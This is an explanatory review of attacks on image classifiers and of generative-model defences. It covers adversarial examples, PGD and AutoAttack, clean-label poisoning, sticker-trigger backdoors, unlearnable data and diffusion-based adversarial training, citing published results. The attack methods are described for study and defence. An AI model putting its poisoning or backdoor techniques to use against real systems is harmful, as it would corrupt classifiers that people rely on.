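# Generative models as defences for image classifiers against adversarial examples and poisoned training data

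## How image classifiers are attacked and what a generative model can do about it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "frog", "truck" or "stop sign". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled example images rather than following written rules. An attacker can exploit this both during training and when the classifier is in use. Tampered training examples can give the classifier faults that the attacker chose. Once it is in use, a small change to a picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make it assign the wrong label. Defenders can use generative models, which produce new images resembling the ones they were trained on, against both kinds of attack.

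### What a classifier computes

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, describe a neural network as a function F with a large set of adjustable numbers θ, its weights. The function takes an image x, written out as a list of colour values, and returns a probability for each class; the class with the highest probability is the label. Training chooses the weights. A loss function L measures how far the output lies from the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability on the correct class: close to zero for a confident right answer, and growing without limit as p shrinks. Training then looks for

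θ* = arg min over θ of Σᵢ L(F_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

the weights with the lowest total loss over the training images. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network. In practice the training program works out how the loss on a small batch of images would respond to each weight (the gradient), shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch.

The same calculation works on pixels. With the weights held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows whether to raise or lower each colour value to increase the loss, and most attacks start from this gradient.

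Research on these attacks relies heavily on three public collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in the same format but 100 classes, with 500 training images in each. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and classifiers commonly process each one at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

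### Evasion: changing the image at test time

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts attacks first by the stage at which they happen. In an evasion attack, which happens after training, the attacker alters the image without changing the classifier. The result is an adversarial example, an image that the classifier mislabels but people still recognise correctly.

The alteration must be small, but "imperceptibly similar" has no good working definition, as Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Most work therefore limits the distance between the altered image and the original. The attacker may submit any valid image within a distance ε of the original, where ε is the perturbation budget. Most work measures this distance with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest shift in any single colour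 value, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the standard ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

Suppose an attacker shifts each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image up or down by exactly 8/255. This change just fits an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but its ℓ2 length is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Conversely, an attacker with that ℓ2 budget could change a single colour value by half its full range, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and budget. Neither norm covers rotations or deformations, which can leave a picture easily recognisable but far from the original by either measure.

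The standard way to search within the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). Under an ℓ∞ budget, one step is

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(F_θ(x⁽ᵏ⁾), y)) ).

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every colour value by a small step η in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε or falls outside the valid range. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε instead of repeating smaller ones.

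PGD can get stuck, but Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that this mattered less than one would expect. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around the same image. The runs ended at many different altered images but at very similar loss values, so the team conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

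As a way of testing defences, plain PGD turned out to be less dependable than that. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of its failures to the fixed step size and to cross-entropy itself. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero and the attacker has nothing to follow. A defender can bring this about, even by accident, by multiplying all the class scores by a large constant, which changes no decision. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

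- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls;
- Auto-PGD on a loss built from ratios of score differences, which rescaling cannot affect, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, again with nine targets;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients at all.

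An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The variety matters, since one published defence classified 89.48% of its test images correctly under the first attack and none under the second. Croce and Hein tested 49 classifiers from published defences and measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported for all but one. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight. AutoAttack has since become the standard test, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank classifiers.

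Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. For the CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein measured 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where the four attacks failed.

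How much damage an attack does also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole system, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and read the answers. One black-box method is to build a substitute classifier, alter images to fool it, and hope that they also fool the target. Zhang and colleagues report results for both kinds of attack on one of their hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers, which had a clean accuracy of 88.64%. Twenty steps of white-box PGD reduced its accuracy to 49.14%. Images made against an ordinary classifier reduced it only to 87.60%, and images made against another hardened classifier reduced it to 70.14%.

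An adaptive attack goes further than a standard white-box test because the attacker designs it for the particular defence. NIST considers this the proper test for any new defence, since many defences have withstood standard attacks and then failed against tailored ones.

### Poisoning: tampering with the training data

Evasion requires control over the image at the moment the classifier is used. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker often lacks this control, for instance at a staffed security desk with a face-recognition camera. Training data may be easier to tamper with, since developers gather so much of it from the open web. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an earlier demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image collection,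 by buying expired domain names that its index still pointed to.

Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker controls and in what the attacker wants. A targeted attack aims at a single test image. The attacker wants the finished classifier to mislabel that one picture and to behave normally otherwise, and does not touch the picture itself. The attack is clean-label if the poisoned training images still carry labels that look correct to a person, so that the attacker needs no influence over labelling. Shafahi and colleagues made such poisons by starting from an ordinary image b of one class (say, a dog) and solving

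p = arg min over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where t is the target (a fish) and f(x) is the network's internal description of an image just before the final layer. The second term keeps the poison looking like the dog; the first drags its internal description onto that of the fish. A human labeller writes "dog". Training then bends the boundary between the classes until the poison falls on the dog side, and the fish next to it goes along.

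When the developer retrained only the last layer of an existing network, an attack with one poison succeeded in all 1,099 trials and lowered test accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on average. The attack is harder when the developer trains all the layers, because the early layers can readjust and move the poison's description back towards those of the dogs. In that case, Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisons per target and reached success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10.

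A backdoor is a planted rule that makes the classifier return the attacker's label whenever a trigger pattern appears, so it works on any image to which the attacker can add the trigger. The attacker therefore needs some control at test time as well as during training. In the standard example, a traffic-sign classifier built by Gu and colleagues read a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed-limit sign, while its accuracy on unmarked signs dropped by less than one percentage point. They assumed a dishonest contractor who runs the whole training process, but tampering with the data alone can be enough. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) separates dirty-label backdoors, in which the attacker also changes the labels of the poisoned images to the desired class, from clean-label ones, in which the labels stay correct and the pattern has to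 influence the output through the network's internal features. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned images.

A routine accuracy check does not reveal targeted poisons or backdoors, and inspecting the images helps little when the labels are correct. Han and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected data from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the correctly labelled poisons.

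Unlearnable data consists of training images perturbed so that a classifier trained on them does badly on ordinary images. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) distinguishes this attack from a backdoor by expected loss. The backdoor attacker wants a low loss towards the chosen label on images that carry the trigger, whereas this attacker wants a high loss on clean images in general. The person perturbing the images often has no malicious aim. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method for people who want to post photographs online without letting companies train on them. The noise stays within 8/255 but, in contrast to an evasion attack, minimises the training loss. There then seems to be nothing left to learn from the images, and the network learns the link between noise and label instead of the content. With the entire CIFAR-10 training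 set treated this way, the test accuracy of ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, fell from 94.77% to 19.93%; guessing would give 10%. Such a large drop is easy to notice, unlike a backdoor. Cleaning these images may defend a classifier against sabotage or remove someone's protection, and the technique is the same in both cases.

### Adversarial training

The most dependable defence against evasion is to train on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

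min over θ of E[ max over δ, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(F_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ, within the budget, that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even after that change. If the developer could drive the inner loss close to zero for every image, no permitted attack would work. In practice, the developer uses PGD to approximate the maximum for each batch against the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses ten PGD steps of size 2/255 for each CIFAR-10 batch, which is typical. These extra gradient computations commonly make adversarial training more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

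Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. TRADES, a variant by Zhang and colleagues, makes this trade-off adjustable by minimising L(F(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(F(x), F(x′)). The first term penalises wrong answers on clean images, and the second penalises the gap between the outputs on a clean image x and on its worst permitted neighbour x′. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 on a CIFAR-10 network increased robust accuracy under PGD from 26.53% to 50.64% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. The second term does not use the label, so unlabelled images can contribute to it.

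More training data generally helps. Adversarial training tends to overfit, with robustness on test images declining while the training loss is still falling. Among the classifiers that Croce and Hein tested, the most robust on CIFAR-10 had trained on additional images. Suitable real images are limited, however, so one use of a generative model is to supply more.

### Four kinds of generative model

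A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. Ideally, training continues until the discriminator can do no better than guess. Sampling is fast because each image takes one pass through the generator, but training can be unstable, and the generator may cover only part of the variety in the data.

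A variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a short, partly random code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. It is trained to rebuild images accurately while keeping the codes close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that decoding a random draw from that distribution gives a new image. The results tend to be blurry, but the blur may help a defender by removing fine perturbations along with the detail.

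An energy-based model is a single network that assigns each image a number, its energy E(x), with the probability of an image proportional to exp(−E(x)). Training lowers the energy of real images and raises that of the model's own samples. Langevin dynamics draws a sample by starting from noise or an existing image and descending the energy in small noisy steps, x ← x − (γ/2)∇E(x) + √γ · noise. The same network can also serve as a classifier. The original paper on JEM, one such hybrid, reported 47.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255, but Croce and Hein later measured 9.92%.

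Diffusion models are now the leading method for image synthesis and the one on which most recent defences rely. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, define a diffusion model as one that learns to invert a gradual noising process. The forward direction needs no learning:

x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · noise,

where the noise is a fresh random draw from a bell curve for every colour value, and α(t) falls from 1 at the start to nearly 0 at the end. At first x(t) is the picture itself; at the end it is practically pure noise. A network trains on many such mixtures to estimate the noise in them, given x(t) and t. The reverse process uses those estimates to remove noise a little at a time. Started from pure noise, it arrives at a new image, and the developer can ask for a particular class by supplying the label as a further input.

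The reverse process can also start partway, from a real picture with some noise added. Suppose α(t) = 0.9 and colour values are scaled from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models. A perturbation of 8/255 of the full range then has size 0.063. The forward step shrinks it to about 0.06 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. The noise is about five times as large as the attacker's change, but the main shapes in the picture survive it.

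### Three uses in defence

A generative model can make adversarial images for the classifier to train on. PGD runs a new search for each image to find a change that fools the classifier, but a trained generator can produce such a change in a single pass. It can also generate whole images that fool the classifier, rather than slightly altering real photographs.

A generative model can also make ordinary images. The developer samples new labelled pictures, adds them to the training set, and runs adversarial training as before, using PGD to attack both the real and the generated images. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 real training images, Huang, Chen and Lin used sets of 1 million, 20 million and 50 million generated ones. In both uses, the generative model is needed only before deployment, so the classifier is no slower than any other network of its size.

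The remaining use is cleaning, or purification. The defender passes a suspect image through the generative model, for example by adding noise and running the reverse process, to try to remove the attacker's change while keeping the content. At test time, the defender does this to every image before the classifier labels it, and the attacker may know about this step. For training data, the defender does it once, before training begins, and aims to remove poisons, backdoor triggers and the noise that makes images unlearnable.

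## Training on adversarial images made by a generative model

Adversarial training with PGD is slow, and it prepares the classifier only for the small pixel changes that PGD is allowed to make. Adversarial images from a generative model might help with either problem. Researchers have made such images in four ways, though several researchers showed only that the images fool classifiers and did not train a classifier on them.

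### Generators that output perturbations

Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, replaced the fast gradient sign method with a small network G. Its input is not the image but a gradient Δ, which shows how the probability of the correct class responds to each colour value. Its output is a perturbation of the same size as the image. They trained G to minimise

F(x + G(Δ))_y + c · ‖G(Δ)‖².

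The first term is the probability that the classifier still assigns to the correct class y after the perturbation, and the second penalises large perturbations. The constant c needs tuning because G makes huge changes if c is too low and none if c is too high. The classifier trains equally on clean and perturbed images, and training alternates between the two networks after each update.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, classifiers trained with Lee and colleagues' method withstood attack better than classifiers trained with the fast gradient sign method, and were more accurate on clean images. The attack was a single gradient step under an ℓ2 limit, computed on the classifier itself or on a substitute. Lee and colleagues did not test against PGD or compare their method with PGD training, so they showed a gain only over a weak form of adversarial training and against a weak attack.

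*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced AdvGAN, whose generator works from the image itself. A discriminator trains alongside the generator to tell perturbed images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards changes that look natural. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), AdvGAN fooled adversarially trained classifiers more often than the fast gradient sign method or an older optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner did. This is evidence that AdvGAN is a good attack, but the AdvGAN paper's description of it as a "promising candidate" for improving adversarial training is a suggestion, not a measured gain.

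Diversity is another reason to try a generator, besides speed. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) points out that attacks with many gradient steps tend to lack it, and that a generator might explore more of the space around an image.

### Searching a generator's latent space

In a GAN or variational autoencoder, slightly changing an image's latent code (the numbers that the model turns into the picture) changes the content, such as the thickness of a pen stroke, rather than just adding noise to the pixels. Real images fill only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel values. The outputs of a good generator approximate this region, which is called the data manifold.

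Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, asked whether ordinary adversarial examples stay on the manifold. The manifold of real photographs isn't known exactly, so they built a dataset with a known one, consisting of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. They attacked classifiers using PGD with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, then searched for the image closest to each adversarial example that the letter-drawing program could have produced. This was almost always the original test image, so the attack had moved the image off the manifold at nearly a right angle, with little change to the letter's size or tilt. They found the same on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

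To attack along the manifold, they encoded an image as z and looked for

max over ζ, ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η, of L(F(dec(z + ζ)), y),

where dec is the decoder that turns codes into images. This is the attacker's usual problem, with the change applied to the code and not to the pixels. For real data they trained a separate generative model for each class, a cross between a variational autoencoder and a GAN. On-manifold adversarial examples turned out to be much harder to find than ordinary ones, and they looked different too. In one, a handwritten 8 lost its tail; in another, a pullover lost its collar.

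An image like that could have turned up in the test set, so a classifier that gets it wrong has made an ordinary mistake. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially the same as generalisation, meaning accuracy on new images. They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, and test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together as the training set grew. The success rate of pixel attacks barely changed, except for classifiers given ordinary adversarial training.

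Training with on-manifold examples therefore lowered test error. The benefit was large on the synthetic letters, especially with few training images, and still significant on EMNIST. It was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where the generative models fitted the data less well. On-manifold training did not improve robustness to ordinary pixel perturbations. Combining it with PGD training made the classifiers more accurate on clean images but less robust than PGD training alone.

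Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, got a better result from latent space, though with PGD doing much of the work. Their search starts from no particular photograph. It looks for two codes, z and z′, that solve

max L(F(G(z)), F(G(z′))) subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + 2ε,

that is, two generated images that are close together but that the classifier treats as differently as possible. Here ε is the attack budget, and η is the distance within which every real image has a generated neighbour. The limit comes from adding up distances. A real image lies within η of some generated image, so its attacked version lies within η + ε of one, and the two generated images nearest to them can be at most 2η + 2ε apart. If the classifier agrees with itself on all such pairs, the argument goes, it should have no adversarial examples near real images.

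The findings of Stutz and colleagues reveal a gap in this argument. If a pixel attack moves a picture off the manifold at a right angle, the attacked picture and the original have the same nearest generated image. Both members of the pair are then identical, so the classifier trivially gives them the same label, but it can still mislabel the attacked picture.

Jalal and colleagues alternated between the two kinds of training. They worked on MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels. Starting from a PGD-trained classifier, they searched for 50 pairs, took one small gradient step to reduce the disagreement on them, and ran five more epochs (full passes through the training data) of PGD training. They repeated this cycle about ten times, using only about 500 pairs in total. More of this training did harm, because the classifier overfitted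 to artefacts of the generator and could end up guessing at random.

Under 40 steps of PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, the final classifier kept 96.26% accuracy, against 89.93% for PGD training alone and 91.88% for TRADES. There is some reason to doubt this gain. When the team raised the budget to 2.5, the PGD-trained classifier fell to 76.09%, but the final classifier fell only to 95.21%. A budget two-thirds larger should make the attack much easier, so such a small drop may mean that PGD was getting stuck. The team tried up to 100 steps of PGD but no other kind of attack in this comparison, and AutoAttack did not yet exist.

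### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model can also make adversarial images from pure noise. There is no original photograph that the image must stay close to, so the only requirements are that people see the intended class and the classifier returns a different one. Researchers call these images unrestricted adversarial examples.

*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) starts from noise and a class label. At each step, the diffusion model removes some of the noise, and PGD then shifts the partly denoised image towards misclassification. The limit on that shift stays below the model's noise level and shrinks as the image becomes clearer. The next denoising step removes the parts of the shift that look unnatural. The method can also start from a photograph, in which case it protects the main object and changes mostly the background. An ImageNet classifier with 38.1% robust accuracy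 at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 labelled only 0.5% of AdvDiffuser's images correctly.

Chen and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on these images and compared them with one given ordinary adversarial training under an ℓ2 budget. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Test | Trained on altered photographs | Trained on images from noise | Trained on both | Ordinary ℓ2 adversarial training |
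|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 81.8 | 61.2 | 67.0 | 90.2 |
| ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | 8.0 | 22.8 | 12.3 | 33.4 |
| ℓ2 attack, 1.0 | 7.8 | 25.4 | 13.6 | 38.6 |
| JPEG-based attack | 3.0 | 17.6 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| Recolouring | 39.0 | 34.4 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Perceptual attack | 35.6 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 0.0 |
| Spatial warping | 1.5 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

All three AdvDiffuser classifiers did worse than the ordinary one against pixel perturbations, even though the comparison is lenient to them. The classifier of Mądry and colleagues, trained with PGD for the ℓ∞ norm, kept 44.04% accuracy at 8/255 even under AutoAttack. Wang et al. (2023) reached 70.69% in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* by using a diffusion model to generate ordinary training images instead of adversarial ones.

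The gains are against attacks that none of the classifiers had trained for. They are clearest against the perceptual attack, which limits changes to the image by a learned measure of visual similarity rather than by pixel distance. This attack reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy to zero but left the others above 30%. Recolouring made little difference either way, and warping defeated nearly every classifier. Among the three, the classifier that did best against pixel attacks also lost the most clean accuracy. A developer who expects ordinary pixel attacks would do better with PGD training.

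Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, object that PGD steps disturb the sampling process and spoil the pictures. They choose a wrong class y′ and add a gentler push after each denoising step:

x(t−1) ← x(t−1) + s · σ(t)² · ∇ log p(y′ | x(t−1)),

where p is the classifier's probability, σ(t)² is the variance of the noise at that step, and s sets the strength. Once a picture is finished, they also adjust the starting noise in the direction that makes the wrong class more likely, and run the process again. On ImageNet the images fooled a PGD-trained classifier 92.4% of the time, compared with 56.2% for AutoAttack at 8/255. PGD training evidently leaves a classifier open to images of this kind, which is the best argument for training on them. Dai and colleagues did not report doing so.

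*VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) generates adversarial images from a user's text description. It steers Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, with a moving average of past gradients. It stops steering as soon as the image fools the classifier and resumes if later denoising undoes the effect. The images fooled an ordinary ImageNet classifier 99.18% of the time and an adversarially trained one 34.68% of the time. *VENOM* does not train a classifier on its images either, so it reports no robustness gain to compare with that of PGD training.

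Newer work has mostly continued in this direction. Alotaibi and Ahmed list eighteen papers on diffusion-based attacks against image classifiers, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 that train classifiers on the resulting images are hard to find. Huang and colleagues do use diffusion models in adversarial training for more than supplying extra data, but they do so by aligning the classifier's internal representations with the diffusion model's, which consistently improved results.

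### When the picture no longer matches its label

An image altered with PGD keeps the label of the original photograph, and that label usually remains correct because a shift of 8/255 will rarely turn a frog into a truck. An image made from noise has only the label that the developer requested, and steering it towards another class can make that label wrong. If the developer requests a frog but steers the image towards "truck", the generator may draw a truck, since that is the most direct way to get that answer from the classifier. Training on the picture with the label "frog" would then teach the classifier a mistake.

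Stutz and colleagues define on-manifold adversarial examples so that the original class must still be the most probable one under the true distribution of images. Nobody can compute that distribution, so they approximated it with generative models, each trained on a single class. Jalal and colleagues do not use labels for their generated pairs, because they penalise only disagreement between the classifier's outputs for the two images. This works as long as both images should get the same answer. In a trial on faces, some pairs differed slightly in facial hair, which a gender classifier might reasonably take into account.

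Dai and colleagues found that GANs often produced images of the wrong class when steered towards adversarial images, and claim that AdvDiff rarely does. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues are less sure about diffusion models. They rebuilt several earlier methods on Stable Diffusion and judged nearly half of the images AdvDiffuser generated from noise to be invalid. They think a fair comparison of such methods on defended or unfamiliar classifiers requires people to remove the corrupted images.

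Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues dropped more than half of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, such as "drake", because they were too ambiguous for the text-to-image model. An ordinary classifier still got only 72% of the unsteered images for the remaining 466 classes right. Some of the images these papers count as successful attacks must therefore be ones that the classifier would have labelled differently from the prompt even without steering, and its label may have been correct.

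### Training a diffusion model on attacked images

Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024), in *Deceptive Diffusion*, changed the diffusion model's training data rather than its sampling process. They first trained an MNIST classifier to 99.02% test accuracy and ran PGD on all 60,000 training images, with an ℓ2 budget of 2 and up to 1,000 steps. The attack succeeded on 51,918 of them. They then trained a diffusion model on these attacked images with their original labels, so that a request for a 3 should produce an image that looks like a 3 but that the classifier mislabels.

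The classifier mislabelled 93.6% of 1,000 generated digits, 100 per class. In a control run with a diffusion model trained on clean digits, the classifier agreed with the requested label 99.5% of the time, so poor image quality does not explain the errors. The diffusion model trained on adversarial images also reproduced the original attack's pattern of errors, although its training data did not include the wrong class that each attacked image led to. For each digit, the pattern of wrong labels correlated with that of the original attack at between 0.79 and 0.98.

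Beerens and colleagues also trained six diffusion models with 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the clean images replaced by their attacked versions. The classifier's accuracy on the generated images fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced. This matters to any defender who trains on generated images, because someone who tampers with a fifth of a diffusion model's training data could cause about a fifth of its output to mislead the classifier, and the model's builders might not notice.

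The paper recommends the method as a source of data for adversarial training, but it does not train a classifier on the generated digits, so it reports no robustness figure under PGD or any other attack. A large gain in robustness is also doubtful because every image comes from an attack on one particular set of weights.

### Why a fixed stock of attacks goes stale

An adversarial image that is the worst case for a classifier's current weights may no longer be the worst case after the next update, because the update is meant to correct the classifier's error on that image. If the developer keeps training on the same set of adversarial images, the classifier can learn those particular images, or an artefact they share, and still be fooled by new adversarial examples close to them. PGD training avoids this by generating new adversarial images against the current weights for every batch.

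As training goes on, a fixed stock of adversarial images comes to resemble images made against a different classifier. The black-box results of Zhang and colleagues suggest how much this matters. A PGD attack using their hardened classifier's own weights reduced its accuracy by almost half, but images made against an ordinary classifier lowered it by only about one percentage point. The difference is large, but the comparison is indirect, because those images came from a separate network and not from an earlier stage of the same one.

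Lee and colleagues alternate updates to the generator and the classifier. They argue that if the classifier changes slowly enough, the generator stays close to its best response. Updating the images from Deceptive Diffusion would mean attacking the whole training set again and training another diffusion model. Steering methods can target the classifier's current weights, but they are slow. Dai and colleagues report 9.2 seconds per ImageNet picture for AdvDiff, the fastest of the unrestricted attacks they timed. At that rate, making one new image for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, one after another, would take about 136 days, and adversarial training needs many passes. Ordinary generated images don't become outdated as the classifier changes, because the developer can make them once and use PGD to attack them afresh in every batch.

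## Adversarial training with generated images

A classifier that sees the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs hundreds of times can learn to resist attacks on those photographs specifically, even when every batch contains fresh attacks. Generated images give the classifier more examples to learn from.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, developers often let a network train for as long as possible, because its accuracy on test images rarely gets worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that prolonged adversarial training can reduce accuracy on attacked test images. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD at 8/255 and tracked its robust accuracy, measured under a 10-step PGD attack. This peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the schedule first reduced the learning rate (the size of the weight updates). By the end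 of training it had dropped to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and also found it on CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and ImageNet, where robust accuracy at 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch that did best on held-out images. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched TRADES, so much of the apparent progress in training methods came from stopping at the right moment. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation, such as blanking out part of a picture or blending two pictures together. None of these clearly beat early stopping, and the only partial exception was adding extra photographs without human labels.

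Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* that adding 500,000 pictures from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset to the training data eliminated robust overfitting. The best CIFAR-10 classifier of the time reached 65.87% robust accuracy with such pictures and 57.14% without them. The dataset's creators withdrew it after finding that it contained offensive images, so this was not a lasting solution.

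### Why robustness takes more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had already given a theoretical reason to expect a shortage. In their simplest model, an "image" is a list of d numbers from one of two overlapping clouds:

x = y · θ* + σ · noise, with y = +1 or −1.

Here θ* is the centre of one cloud, with entries of about size 1, and the noise level σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). They proved that one labelled example is enough for an ordinary accuracy of at least 99%. The classifier takes w = y · x from that example and labels every new x by the sign of the sum Σ wᵢxᵢ. To resist ℓ∞ changes of a fixed size ε, however, it needs a number of examples that grows roughly as

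n ≈ ε² · √d.

Averaging this many examples is enough, and no learning method can succeed with substantially fewer (the proof leaves a gap of a factor of log d).

This is because a single example gives weights that are mostly noise. On an unattacked image, the errors from the d weights largely cancel out. An attacker can stop them from cancelling by shifting every number by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε · Σ|wᵢ|. Noisy weights make this total large, and only more examples will average the noise away. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, though this figure is only suggestive because photographs don't form two round clouds. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) calls the difference between the two requirements the sample complexity gap.

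The size of the gap depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a model of images in which every pixel is black or white, as most are in MNIST, and found that a classifier needs no extra training data if it first rounds each pixel to black or white. This shortcut isn't available for CIFAR-10, where their adversarially trained network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of the attacked test images correctly.

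### From generator to robust classifier

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, asked whether a generative model could replace the extra photographs. Their method, which they had first described in the paper by Rebuffi and colleagues, has five steps:

1. Train a generative model on the 50,000 training images and nothing else.
2. Train an ordinary, non-robust classifier F₀ on the same images. Theirs labelled 95.68% of the test images correctly.
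3. Sample new images from the generative model and store them. Most of the experiments used one million.
4. Label each new image with F₀.
5. Train the robust classifier on batches that mix real and generated images, and attack every image in the batch.

The objective is the usual one for adversarial training, split into two parts:

min over θ of α · E_real[ max over δ of L(F_θ(x + δ), y) ] + (1 − α) · E_gen[ max over δ of L(F_θ(x + δ), F₀(x)) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

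The first part covers real images with their true labels, and the second covers generated images with the labels from F₀. The mixing ratio α is the share of real images in each batch. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary adversarial training, while at α = 0 the classifier trains only on generated images. F₀ labels each generated image before PGD alters it, so F₀ does not have to be robust.

Gowal and colleagues used the TRADES loss with ten attack steps. They also used weight averaging, in which the finished classifier uses a running average of the weights from successive training steps. Rebuffi and colleagues had found that averaging helps most when robust accuracy holds steady during training, so it works well with anything that prevents robust overfitting.

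### Blurry images also help

Before trying a full generative model, Gowal and colleagues ran a control. For each CIFAR-10 class, they fitted a single Gaussian (a multidimensional bell curve) to the pixel values of its 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 samples from it. The samples are extremely blurry, but adding them to the training set raised robust accuracy by 0.93 percentage points when 80% of each batch was real. Every share of real images between 50% and 90% gave some improvement. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since ten baseline runs varied by only about 0.39 points around their mean of 54.44%.

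To explain this, they worked out conditions under which training on generated images would be as good as training on the true distribution. One condition is that F₀ labels every realistic image correctly. If the robust classifier has limited capacity, the generator must also match the true distribution exactly. With unlimited capacity, the generator only needs to have a nonzero chance of producing any realistic image, and to never produce an image that is within the attack budget of a realistic one but that F₀ labels differently.

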